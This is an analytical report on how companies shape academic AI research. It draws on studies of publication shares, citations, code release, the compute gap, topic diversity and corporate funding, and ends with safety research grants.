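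At leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020, according to the 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 11.5 percent because it covers an earlier year and a small group of prestigious venues, and it gives companies full credit for joint papers. Conferences of all kinds accounted for only 23.8 percent of the publications in Stanford HAI's count.

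*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) allows a fairer comparison between AI papers in general and those at major conferences, because it applies the same rules to both samples. Färber and Tampakis sorted AI papers from 2012 to 2021 in a Microsoft database into university, company-only and joint papers. A company author appeared on 7 percent of about 77,000 papers in journals and conferences, compared with 19 percent of about 24,000 papers at five major AI conferences. Companies therefore have a much larger presence in the venues that AI researchers follow most closely. The exact shares are uncertain because Färber and Tampakis had to leave out about 40 percent of the AI papers they found, due to missing affiliations.

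### Citations per paper

Färber and Tampakis also compared average citations per paper. They repeated the comparison without the most successful companies, and then for electrical engineering, a field outside AI.

| Sample | University papers | Company-only papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all journals and conferences | 17.2 | 83.6 |
| The same, without Google | 17.2 | 41.3 |
| The same, without the top three companies | 17.2 | 24.3 |
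| AI, five major conferences | 24.3 | 80.1 |
| Electrical engineering | 8.3 | 7.4 |

Much of the gap comes from a few highly cited papers. Google wrote nearly one in seven of the 1,500 company-only papers but received more than half of their citations. Its BERT paper was cited more than 15,000 times, which alone raises the average for company-only papers by about 10 citations.

A typical company paper has a much smaller lead in citations. Excluding Google, the median company-only paper had five citations and the median university paper had three. At the five major conferences, both medians were five.

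To limit the influence of a few extremely highly cited papers, Färber and Tampakis also gave each paper a score from 1, for the bottom half by citations, to 6, for the top 1 percent. A random selection of papers would average 1.91. University papers averaged almost exactly that, company-only papers 2.34 and joint papers 2.67. Joint papers may score highest because companies choose to work with academics who are already highly cited.

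Companies' citation advantage is fairly new. In 2012 the three groups averaged nearly the same number of citations per paper, but company-only papers from 2015 averaged about 300 and university papers 21. This timing fits the rise of deep learning. Electrical engineering has no similar gap, which suggests that company papers don't attract more citations in every field.

More recent data on generative AI show a similar gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that papers from the five companies averaged 78 citations between January 2020 and March 2025, compared with 22 for papers from the six universities. Google DeepMind had more citations than the top four universities combined. OpenAI had 17,709, which is an undercount because the dataset lacks an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions that has about 13,000 citations.

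Citations are an imperfect guide to influence over what academics study. A researcher who uses BERT to sort film reviews will usually cite Google's paper, even if Google didn't influence her choice of question. The topics of papers are more direct evidence. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues analysed 16,979 papers on language models in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (2023). In the 2024 version, they report that papers written jointly by academics and companies tend to focus on the same topics as company papers. Companies may be steering their academic partners, or choosing partners who already work on those topics.

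### A smaller share since 2021

Companies wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021, 19 of those from 2022 and only 6 of those from 2024, according to Stanford HAI. These numbers appear to cover company-only papers, since Google alone contributed to 7 of the top 100 for 2024.

The fall in company-only papers from 19 to 6 is probably too large to be chance. If each place on the list were an independent draw, the fall would be nearly three standard errors. But companies may have written more of their best papers with academics, which would lower the company-only count even if companies had lost no influence.

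Evidence from conferences suggests that this is not the whole explanation. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers with a company author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had dropped notably by 2024. This count includes joint papers, so a move from company-only to joint work could not have caused the drop. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that collaboration at leading conferences seemed to weaken in 2022 and 2023, after a surge around 2020.

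Citation lag could account for part of the fall among the most-cited papers. Because every year's list has 100 papers, lag would reduce the company count only if company papers take longer than others to pull ahead. There is some sign that they do, since Färber and Tampakis found that the company advantage shrank for papers from the last three years of their data. The number for 2024 may therefore rise as citations accumulate, and Stanford HAI warns that the list can change.

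Gaps in the database are another possible cause. Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* notes that OpenAlex contains no papers from Anthropic and omits papers that companies publish only on their own websites. These gaps lower the company count every year, but they would cause a fall only if companies had moved more of their important work to their websites after 2022. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) suggests that companies are moving away from conferences towards cheaper and faster ways to publish.

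*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that the number of company-only AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, rose by about 105 percent from 2023 to 2024 and by another 20 percent in 2025. By then it was about 3.5 times as high as in 2021. The exact growth is uncertain because these figures include an estimate for papers with unknown affiliations, but they make it unlikely that companies in general have pulled back from publishing.

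The number of academic papers on arXiv grew even faster, according to the same study, so companies can publish more papers and still account for a smaller share of the total. Movva and colleagues found similar growth in research on language models, where half of all first authors in 2023 were new.

The arXiv figures don't show whether the leading companies are publishing less. A preprint from a small start-up counts as much as one from Google, so growth among smaller firms could hide a decline among the leading ones.

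### Are leading companies holding papers back?

Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The study cites the journalists Heikkilä and Morris, who discussed whether DeepMind was deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. It also suggests that researchers who work on a product may have less time to write papers, since DeepMind used to be a pure research laboratory but now also develops Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

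Several other institutions in the same data also published notably less in 2024, including Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington. The three universities had no comparable product to protect. Stanford HAI found that total AI publications grew by 6.3 percent that year, so a real decline at three leading universities would be surprising.

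Part of the fall probably comes from the data. Both studies rely on OpenAlex, and Stanford HAI found that the share of publications with no known country jumped to 39.3 percent in 2024, which it attributes to changes in the database's coverage. Fractional authorship may also contribute, because an institution's count falls when its papers have more outside co-authors, even if it takes part in the same number of papers.

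DeepMind's fall was still larger than the universities', in both absolute and proportional terms. Deliberate withholding could explain the difference, but so could the move into products. Paper counts cannot establish a motive. Internal publication rules, or interviews with researchers whose papers a company had blocked, would be much better evidence.

Companies have reasons both to publish their research and to keep it secret. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that publishing helps a company recruit, impresses investors and can prevent a rival from patenting the same idea. Secrecy stops rivals from copying a result, which becomes more valuable as competition grows, especially for methods that improve a product.

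By withholding results, companies could affect what academics study even if academics never learn about them. A professor might spend two years duplicating a result that a company has kept secret, or leave a question to companies that have no plans to study it.

### Code

A company can also publish a paper without releasing the code. An academic who wants to check or extend the method may then have to rebuild it from the description, which takes time and can introduce mistakes.

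Besiroglu and colleagues sampled 565 papers from NeurIPS and examined the 94 that presented new machine-learning models, 69 of which came with code. They then estimated how the chance of releasing code varied with the share of company authors, after accounting for the year and the number of authors.

Going from no company authors to only company authors multiplied the odds of releasing code by *e*^−1.52, or about 0.22. All-academic teams released code for 81.4 percent of their papers, which is odds of about 4.4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.22 gives odds of about 0.96 to 1, or a probability of 49 percent, so the estimated difference is about 32 percentage points. The study's main text describes company-only teams as "about 32% less likely" to release code, but going from 81 to 49 percent is a relative drop of about 40 percent.

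With only 94 papers, the estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 62 percentage points. After accounting for authorship, the odds of releasing code were about eight times as high in 2021 as in the earliest year of the sample.

Other studies also find companies less open. According to *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of human-computer interaction research, Movva and colleagues found that companies wrote an outsize share of the most-cited papers on language models but tended to be less open about their models, data and methods. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* found that companies shared code for their papers less often, although they have documented their experiments more fully since 2018.

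That improvement may partly reflect companies no longer submitting their most commercially sensitive work, which would make company papers appear more open on average. The study suggests that the remaining company papers at conferences may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds.

Developers of leading models rarely release their training code. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had none available. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without training code and only four with open-source code, according to Stanford HAI. Even when academics can download a model's weights, they also need the code and data to repeat its training with one step changed, which is often the most direct way to find out what caused a fault.

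## Has the compute gap changed what academics in machine learning study?

Academics in machine learning have changed topics a great deal since 2012, and academic-only teams write a smaller share of papers in subfields where compute matters more. It is much less certain that the compute gap caused either pattern. The main studies measure who publishes, or which words and topics appear in papers, but none follows individual academics before and after their access to compute changed.

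### Why cause is hard to prove

A professor's list of publications can show that she changed subjects without showing why. Suppose she worked on Bayesian statistics in 2012 and was adapting BERT to new tasks by 2020. She may have given up experiments that her university could no longer afford, or found that neural networks solved her problem better. Or she may have noticed that students wanted to work on language models and that reviewers had lost interest in her old subject.

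High compute costs and company dominance are separate causes. Training a large model would be expensive even if no company had done it. A company can influence a professor with a free model or a job offer without changing what her university can afford.

These explanations make different predictions. If cost is the reason, academics with the fewest chips should leave expensive topics first, and some should return when they get more chips. If the new method is better, well-equipped academics should switch as readily as poorly equipped ones. If fashion is the reason, academics should also move between topics that cost the same.

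Testing these predictions would require a sudden change in access that the academics did not choose, a similar group whose access stayed the same, and several years of papers from each person. Suppose a new public cluster opens to some universities. Among academics who can use it, the share of papers that train a language model from scratch rises from 5 to 15 percent. Among similar academics elsewhere, it rises from 5 to 11 percent. The estimated effect of the cluster is

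(15 − 5) − (11 − 5) = 4 percentage points.

The other 6 points come from whatever affected both groups, such as a better method or a trend in the field. Following individuals matters because a university might hire language-model specialists when its cluster opens, and its papers would then change even if none of its existing staff changed topic. The comparison would also fail if the university had bought the cluster because its staff were already planning to train language models.

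### Compute words and academic-only papers

Besiroglu and colleagues looked for signs of the compute gap in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers published between 2012 and 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. They listed the most common words in abstracts describing models trained with at least 10¹⁹ FLOP and chose those they expected to indicate large-scale computing. They then compared how often these words appeared in each subfield with the share of its papers written by academic-only teams.

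A 10 percent rise in compute words was associated with a 1.73 percent fall in the academic-only share. The fall was larger in language subfields, at 2.18 percent in machine translation, 2.43 percent in natural language processing and 2.76 percent in language modelling.

Besiroglu and colleagues do not make clear whether the fall of 1.73 in academic-only teams' share of a subfield's papers is in percent or percentage points. If the share started at 70 percent, it would drop to 68.8 percent in the first case and 68.3 percent in the second. The slope they report for the accompanying chart, −0.122, doesn't show which they mean.

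The effect is modest on either reading. Words about compute became 17.8 percent more common in academic abstracts and 33 percent more common in company abstracts, apparently over the whole period. Even if the relationship were entirely causal, growth of that size would lower the academic-only share by only about 3 to 6 percent, or percentage points, which is far less than the academic decline in training large models.

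The word list is also a rough measure of compute. It includes "GPU" and "trillion", but also "size", "memory", "days" and "engineering", which can appear in a paper about almost anything. GPT, GShard and Megatron, which are also on the list, are names of company models or software, so a subfield could score higher partly because companies were active in it. The threshold for choosing the abstracts, 10¹⁹ FLOP, was low by current standards, since four A100s could perform that much computation in under six hours. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the general pattern held under reasonable changes to the list.

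A more serious problem is that causation could run in the opposite direction, with the arrival of companies making compute words more common. For example, academic-only teams might publish 800 of a subfield's 1,000 papers. If Google then added 100 papers about training on large clusters, compute words would become more common and the academic-only share would fall from 80 to 73 percent, even though no academic had changed topic. A breakthrough such as the transformer could have a similar effect by both attracting companies and making larger models worthwhile. Academics who start writing with company partners also lower the academic-only share, even if they keep the same topic.

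Besiroglu and colleagues found a clearer difference in subject matter when they compared leading papers on language technology. High-profile company papers often dealt with the engineering of large training runs, such as how to split a run across many chips or keep it stable, while top academic papers mostly did not. This fits the compute gap well, since few academics carry out large training runs. But it doesn't show that academics abandoned these problems or deferred to companies on them, because many of them arose only when companies began training very large models.

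### Building on company models

When Google released BERT's weights in 2018, university groups could suddenly adapt or examine the model on a few chips. Training even a medium-sized BERT could cost too much for a university project, according to Besiroglu and colleagues.

To measure the response, Besiroglu and colleagues searched every NeurIPS paper from 2018 to 2022 for BERT and two close relatives, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They counted papers that adapted BERT or investigated how it worked, but not those that only used it as one of several models for comparison. The number of these papers more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65, or about 3 percent of the conference's papers. The study of BERT became known as BERTology.

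These figures are only indirect evidence about academics, because they include papers by company researchers. They also leave out the specialist language conferences, where BERT papers were probably more common. A better test would compare academics with company researchers before and after BERT's release, since researchers inside Google needed the free weights much less.

Any increase found by such a test could still be interpreted in two ways. A student who studies how BERT represents grammar is studying a company's model, but without it she might have had to study a much weaker one. Companies may also hope that releasing a model will attract work on particular questions. Besiroglu and colleagues cite OPT, a family of language models from Meta, whose developers noted that the release could help outside researchers work on robustness, bias and toxicity.

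Academics still study large models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* counts 4,851 papers on foundation models from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies. Universities train very few of the largest models on their own, so many of these academics are probably adapting, testing or explaining models that others built.

### Elite universities and the rest

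Ahmed and Wahed come closer to a causal design. They collected 171,394 papers published at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences covered AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing. They treated the 2012 image-recognition contest as a shock, because few researchers had foreseen how well neural networks trained on GPUs would perform.

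For each AI conference, they estimated how many papers each group of institutions would have published without the shock. They used generalised synthetic control, which finds patterns in the other 47 conferences that matched the AI conferences before 2012 and projects them forward. The estimated effect is the actual number of papers minus the projected number.

The table gives the average effect in papers per conference per year and groups universities by their position in the QS World University Rankings. The "full credit" column counts a paper once for every group with an author on it, and the "shared credit" column uses fractional authorship.

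| Group | Full credit | Shared credit |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

Ahmed and Wahed's discussion also gives a loss of 8 papers for universities ranked 201–300, but their introduction and results table both give 14.

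The estimates adjust for each conference's size, so the negative numbers do not necessarily mean that lower-ranked universities published fewer papers than before. Their output may have grown, but more slowly than the conferences did.

Much of the elite universities' gain may have come from working with companies. Their joint papers with companies rose by about 26 per conference per year, equal to nearly two-thirds of their total gain. Companies' joint papers with universities rose by about 41, while the papers companies wrote on their own rose by only 8.

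Two checks support the finding that something specific to AI changed around 2012. Ahmed and Wahed found no comparable effect on large technology companies' papers at software engineering conferences, and none at AI conferences when they used 2009 as the date of the shock. However, they acknowledge that the later estimates for companies may be too high, because companies could have moved researchers into AI from the fields used for comparison. The same could be true of universities.

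This study has a sudden event, the 2012 contest, and a comparison group, but the contest changed too many things at once. It showed that deep learning worked better, made GPUs more valuable and made the subject fashionable. The winning team came from a university, so the first move towards deep learning was not a response to company dominance.

Ahmed and Wahed tried to isolate the effect of compute by using OpenAI's estimates of how much compute the best-known models needed each year. As this amount grew after 2012, companies and elite universities gained papers while universities ranked below 100 lost them. But there is only one figure per year for all institutions, so anything else that grew quickly over the same years, such as company hiring, could produce the same result.

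Their main results concern who published, and only a smaller comparison of words deals with topics. They scored each term in the abstracts from AAAI, a large AI conference, between 2012 and 2018. A term's score was its share of the words in an abstract, multiplied by

log(number of abstracts ÷ number of abstracts containing the term),

so words that appear almost everywhere count for little. Large technology companies scored highest on terms for deep learning. Universities ranked 301–500 put more emphasis on older methods, such as support vector machines (a way of sorting data into classes) and Bayesian models, and on the cost of computation.

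A shortage of GPUs could explain this, by keeping some academics on methods that need less compute. Those academics may also have lacked training in deep learning or preferred the problems they were already working on. The comparison combines seven years of papers, so it doesn't show whether anyone changed topic.

### Has AI research become narrower?

Another way to look for an effect is to check whether researchers now study a narrower range of topics. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) studied AI papers on arXiv up to August 2020. They used a program to group words that tended to occur together into 750 topics, and removed 193 that were too general or hard to interpret. They then measured topic diversity in three ways.

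Their balance measure depends on how evenly papers are spread across topics. The Weitzman measure adds up the distances between topics and ignores how popular each one is, so it can stay high while nearly everyone works on the same thing. The Rao-Stirling measure combines popularity and distance. *Diversity and interdisciplinarity* gives its formula as

Δ = Σ *pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ*, summed over all *i* ≠ *j*,

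where *pᵢ* is the share of work on topic *i* and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between topics *i* and *j*. Klinger and colleagues based the distances on how often topics appeared in the same papers.

For example, suppose a field divides its work equally between image recognition and video recognition, which are 0.2 apart. Its diversity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If it divides its work equally between image recognition and symbolic logic, which are 0.9 apart, its diversity is 0.45. If every distance were 1, the field would score 0.5 either way. *Can technology life-cycles be indicated by diversity in patent classifications?* points out that the formula then reduces to one minus the Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration.

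The balance and Rao-Stirling measures of diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising from 2017. Klinger and colleagues found broadly the same pattern with a different topic program, a wider definition of AI and equal samples of papers from each year, though some of these tests showed a slight decline at the end. AI research became more varied during the first years of the deep learning boom, while companies were increasing their presence, and then levelled off, so "stagnation" describes the result better than "narrowing". The data end more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover any changes in topics since then.

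The comparison between companies and other institutions gave a clearer result. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without one, all from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure. They concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware for deep learning. Papers without company authors focused more on medical imaging, healthcare, law and ethics.

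The evidence is weaker for individual institutions. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, adjusting for how much each one published. Their table marks all 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations as significant at the 10 percent level or better. But judging by the t-values printed beside them, only five are significant at the usual 5 percent level and two more at 10 percent.

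MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley appeared to be among the organisations with the least diverse research, along with Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for single institutions are very uncertain. Those four universities also worked with companies more than most other universities did, but this may be because companies chose partners who were already strong in deep learning.

A paper with a company author also received about twice as many citations as one without, even after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic, year and number of institutions. This may give companies a way to influence other researchers' choices. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites Klinger and colleagues to support the view that companies seem to be steering research towards a limited number of themes. But Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and suggest testing whether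 institutions change topics after they start working with companies.

They also acknowledge that diversity can come from a lack of resources. A department that keeps using support vector machines because it cannot afford GPUs adds to the field's diversity, but its researchers may prefer other methods. Giving every university more chips would give academics more choice but could reduce the measured diversity of AI research.

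### The hardware lottery

Researchers can crowd into a few topics without any pressure from companies. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea sometimes wins because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Deep learning is her main example. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, which works out how to adjust a network's weights to reduce its errors. But ordinary processors were badly suited to the matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as logical rules, fitted the programming languages and machines of the time much better. GPUs, designed for graphics and video games, later proved very good at matrix multiplication. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to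 recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

The same chips can discourage research on other ideas. Capsule networks are an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but much less efficiently on GPUs and Google's AI chips. A doctoral student with four GPUs therefore has a good reason to avoid capsule networks, even if no company is interested in her work.

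*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models. It warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model starts with noise and refines it into text over several steps.

Companies still play some part in this explanation. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers favour designs with a commercial use. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware too, and recommends that they write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would help create a market for them.

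The hardware lottery should move academics and companies towards the same methods if they all use the same kind of chip, but a compute gap that leaves academics with too few chips should move them towards methods that need less compute than the ones companies use. The data from before 2020 fit both patterns to some extent, since elite universities became more like companies while lower-ranked ones put more emphasis on older methods. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

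### Studies from 2025 and 2026

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study with a stronger causal design. The papers it found mostly add correlations.

*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that company researchers favour citing other company papers, while academics are less inclined to cite within their own sector. It suggests that the pattern may be related to rising demand for compute and that academic research may be adjusting to it. However, academics could cite more company papers without changing the questions they study.

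*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* found that the GPU capacity reported in papers on language technology varied systematically with topic. Papers with more capacity tended to score somewhat higher on several citation measures, but capacity explained little of the difference between papers. This suggests that citations give academics only a weak incentive to choose topics that need more computing power. However, the study covers only papers accepted at leading conferences, so it would miss academics who left a topic because reviewers kept asking for experiments they could not afford.

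Computing credits from companies could provide better evidence. If a company has more good applicants than it can support, those it turns down can serve as a comparison group, because their later papers suggest what the successful applicants might have studied without the credits. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) analyses such credits in science more broadly, and discloses that its authors received some from OpenAI.

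## Does company funding steer university research?

Companies fund university research through grants, fellowships, cloud credits, joint appointments and conference sponsorship. Many AI academics receive this money, and in some other fields it goes to certain topics more than others. But none of the main studies shows that company funding made AI researchers change what they studied.

### Forms of company funding

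A professor who applies for a company grant has to propose something the company wants to pay for, so a call for proposals can influence her research plans before she receives any money. A company fellowship supports a student or researcher for a fixed period and often includes a mentor from the company, who may suggest the project. A professor who holds a joint post at a university and a company encounters the company's problems every week. Sponsoring a conference influences research less directly, but a sponsor's employees may also organise workshops there and help decide which questions get discussed.

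Cloud credits pay for a particular company's machines or models, which can limit the questions a researcher can ask. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan examined 104,226 papers from across the sciences that cite foundation models. Papers that acknowledged company credits were less likely to use open-weight models. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to use them, and to adapt or build on a model. However, researchers who have already decided to study a closed model have a reason to ask for credits, so the choice of model may come before the funding.

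### Funding acknowledged in AI papers

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and colleagues identified funders from the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers at ten AI conferences. They treated a funder as a company if it was neither public nor non-profit. NeurIPS is missing because Scopus, the database they used, did not include it.

The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 4 percent in 2016 and 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10 percent of papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded about 51 percent. The remaining papers acknowledged no funding, though some may have received it.

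According to the abstract, the 49,800 papers date from 1998 to 2022, but the table below covers only the last five years and adds up to the same total. The comparisons between groups are therefore probably based on those five years.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | h-index | "Highly cited" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
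| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

The percentages in the last column are misleading. A group's h-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each. The percentages match the h-index divided by the number of papers, so a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while one with public or non-profit funding needed 893. This calculation also favours small groups. Adding a second set of 4,801 company-funded papers with the same citation counts would raise the h-index but not double it, so the percentage would fall. The medians are a fairer comparison, and the median for company-funded papers is still much higher.

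To measure insularity, Gnewuch and colleagues took the share of citations in company-funded papers that went to other company-funded papers, then subtracted the average share of citations that went to company-funded papers across all three groups. The score was 2 percentage points, as it would be if the share were 12 percent for company-funded papers and 9 percent for each of the other groups, for an average of 10 percent. The study's full title refers to "greater insularity", but the other two groups scored higher for citing papers of their own kind.

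Recency is measured by the average age of the papers a paper cites. This was 4.79 years for company-funded papers, 4.92 for those with public or non-profit funding and 5.03 for those with no funding. (An appendix table gives the last figure as 5.08.) The first two differ by about seven weeks, which is too little to infer much about anyone's research agenda.

All these results could also have arisen if companies had funded work that academics would have done anyway. Language technology accounted for 31 percent of company-funded papers and computer vision for 27 percent, but companies may have chosen applicants who already worked on those subjects.

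### AI ethics and the comparison with tobacco

Company funding causes most concern when academics study the harm that the funder's products might do. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked for financial ties between large technology companies and computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on it between January 2015 and April 2020.

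| Professors | Company funding | None found | Unknown | Share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Working on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

Professors who worked on AI ethics were no more likely to have received company funding than AI professors in general. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past employment, internships and funding during graduate study, 32 of the 33 ethics professors with known histories had a tie to a company. They counted one summer internship the same as a large current grant. If none of the 16 professors with unknown histories had a tie, the share would drop from 97 to 65 percent.

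Abdalla and Abdalla also found 17 commentaries on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science*, 10 of which had an author with a past or present tie. Gnewuch and colleagues later cited this result as 59 percent of papers on the subject in "top AI journals", which makes it sound much broader than it is.

The comparison with tobacco companies refers to how they funded research after studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. They set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which by 1986 claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research. Most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often controlled the funding and refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. They also supported research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

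Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge several weaknesses in their comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' internal documents, but no similar evidence exists for technology companies, and the two say they cannot prove any intention to influence academics. Technology also has large benefits, and its harms are harder to trace than a death from lung cancer. Academics may need a company's permission to study its systems, so critical research can require a tie to the company. Abdalla and Abdalla chose tobacco partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction", which they hoped would make computer scientists take conflicts of interest more seriously.

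Historians of tobacco know which kinds of research proposal the industry's lawyers turned down, whereas Abdalla and Abdalla recorded who received company money but not whether it changed their topics. Their most direct evidence of pressure is a report that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some papers. Abdalla and Abdalla only suggest that companies may vet university grants in a similar way.

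### Changing a field without changing anyone's mind

A company can also influence a field by funding researchers who already study what it prefers. Holman and Bruner used the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry funding can bias a research community without corrupting any individual.

Suppose 50 researchers study how a social media platform's design affects its users, and another 50 study the users' own habits. A company funds 20 of the researchers studying habits, and each uses the money to train two extra students, who stay with the subject. Now 90 researchers study habits and 50 study design, so the share studying habits has risen from 50 to 64 percent without anyone changing topic or being dishonest.

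Research on social media fits this account. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 percent, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and uncommon in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. A company might well prefer the first subject because it directs attention to users' behaviour rather than to its product.

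Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether ties to companies changed researchers' priorities or companies chose researchers whose priorities already suited them. Either could skew what the field studies, but only the first would mean that academics had changed topic. Food research has a similar pattern. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40 percent of the industry-sponsored projects in one study focused on lack of exercise and 10 percent on highly processed food.

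The social media study also casts doubt on funding counts based on acknowledgements. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the articles and found that published acknowledgements and public lists of awards revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded these academics. The group was small and may be unusual, but if AI researchers are similar, the true share of company-funded papers could be far above 10 percent.

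### Company money in plant science

Company funding doesn't always make research narrower. For his 2010 paper "Industry Induces Academic Science to Know Less about More", the sociologist James Evans studied more than 18,000 articles on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small flowering plant that biologists use as a model for other plants. He mapped how the articles were connected by theme, method and citation, then compared each article's position with its source of funding.

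Government-funded work tended to cluster around established theories, according to the university's summary, *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010). Industry-funded work strayed further from them, trying new combinations of genes, new techniques and unexplored biological processes. Evans argues that government grants encourage applicants to stay within accepted theories because other scientists decide who gets them, while companies care more about a useful discovery than about the theory behind it. He also warned that too much company funding could weaken theoretical understanding and the patient work of confirming results.

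This is better evidence about research content than a count of funded professors, because it connects money to what each article studied. All the articles concerned the same plant, so the result cannot come from companies preferring a different organism. But companies may have chosen scientists who were already adventurous. AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science*, which summarises a 2006 version, says the data strongly supported the idea that industry made academics more exploratory, and more modestly supported the idea that government funding made them less so.

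Company funding could influence AI research through the same mechanism, but it may push the research in a different direction. In plant science, company funding was associated with work further from the field's established theories. In AI, companies developed many of the central methods, including the transformer, and Klinger and colleagues found that company papers were less diverse than others. An academic who accepts company funding to work on language models is probably moving towards the centre of the field.

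Some academics also say company money gives them more freedom. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby in which industry-funded academics published more and were able to study more novel and interesting topics.

### Grants for safety research in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no public register of the grants that frontier developers give to academics, so the evidence comes mostly from the developers' announcements. These list the amounts and preferred topics but rarely include the full contract.

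OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project in February 2026, as MLex's *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety* (2026) reports. The UK's AI Security Institute runs this fund, which totalled more than £27 million, so OpenAI supplied about a fifth. Most projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and their subjects include computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not affect how the fund selects projects. This arrangement gives OpenAI much less control than its own grant programme would.

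In the same announcement, OpenAI says that companies like itself are well placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent researchers can explore conceptual and theoretical questions. The size of the grants encourages a similar division of work, because the whole $7.5 million would buy little more than the chips needed to train one fairly small language model in a month.

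Fellowships bring outside researchers closer to a company's priorities. OpenAI (2026) announced a safety fellowship that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. The fellowship's priorities include evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. Five months is enough to test an existing model but probably not to develop a new theory. Anthropic's similar programme on alignment, interpretability and security offers money, mentors and computing power. Its fellows typically publish their research, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026).

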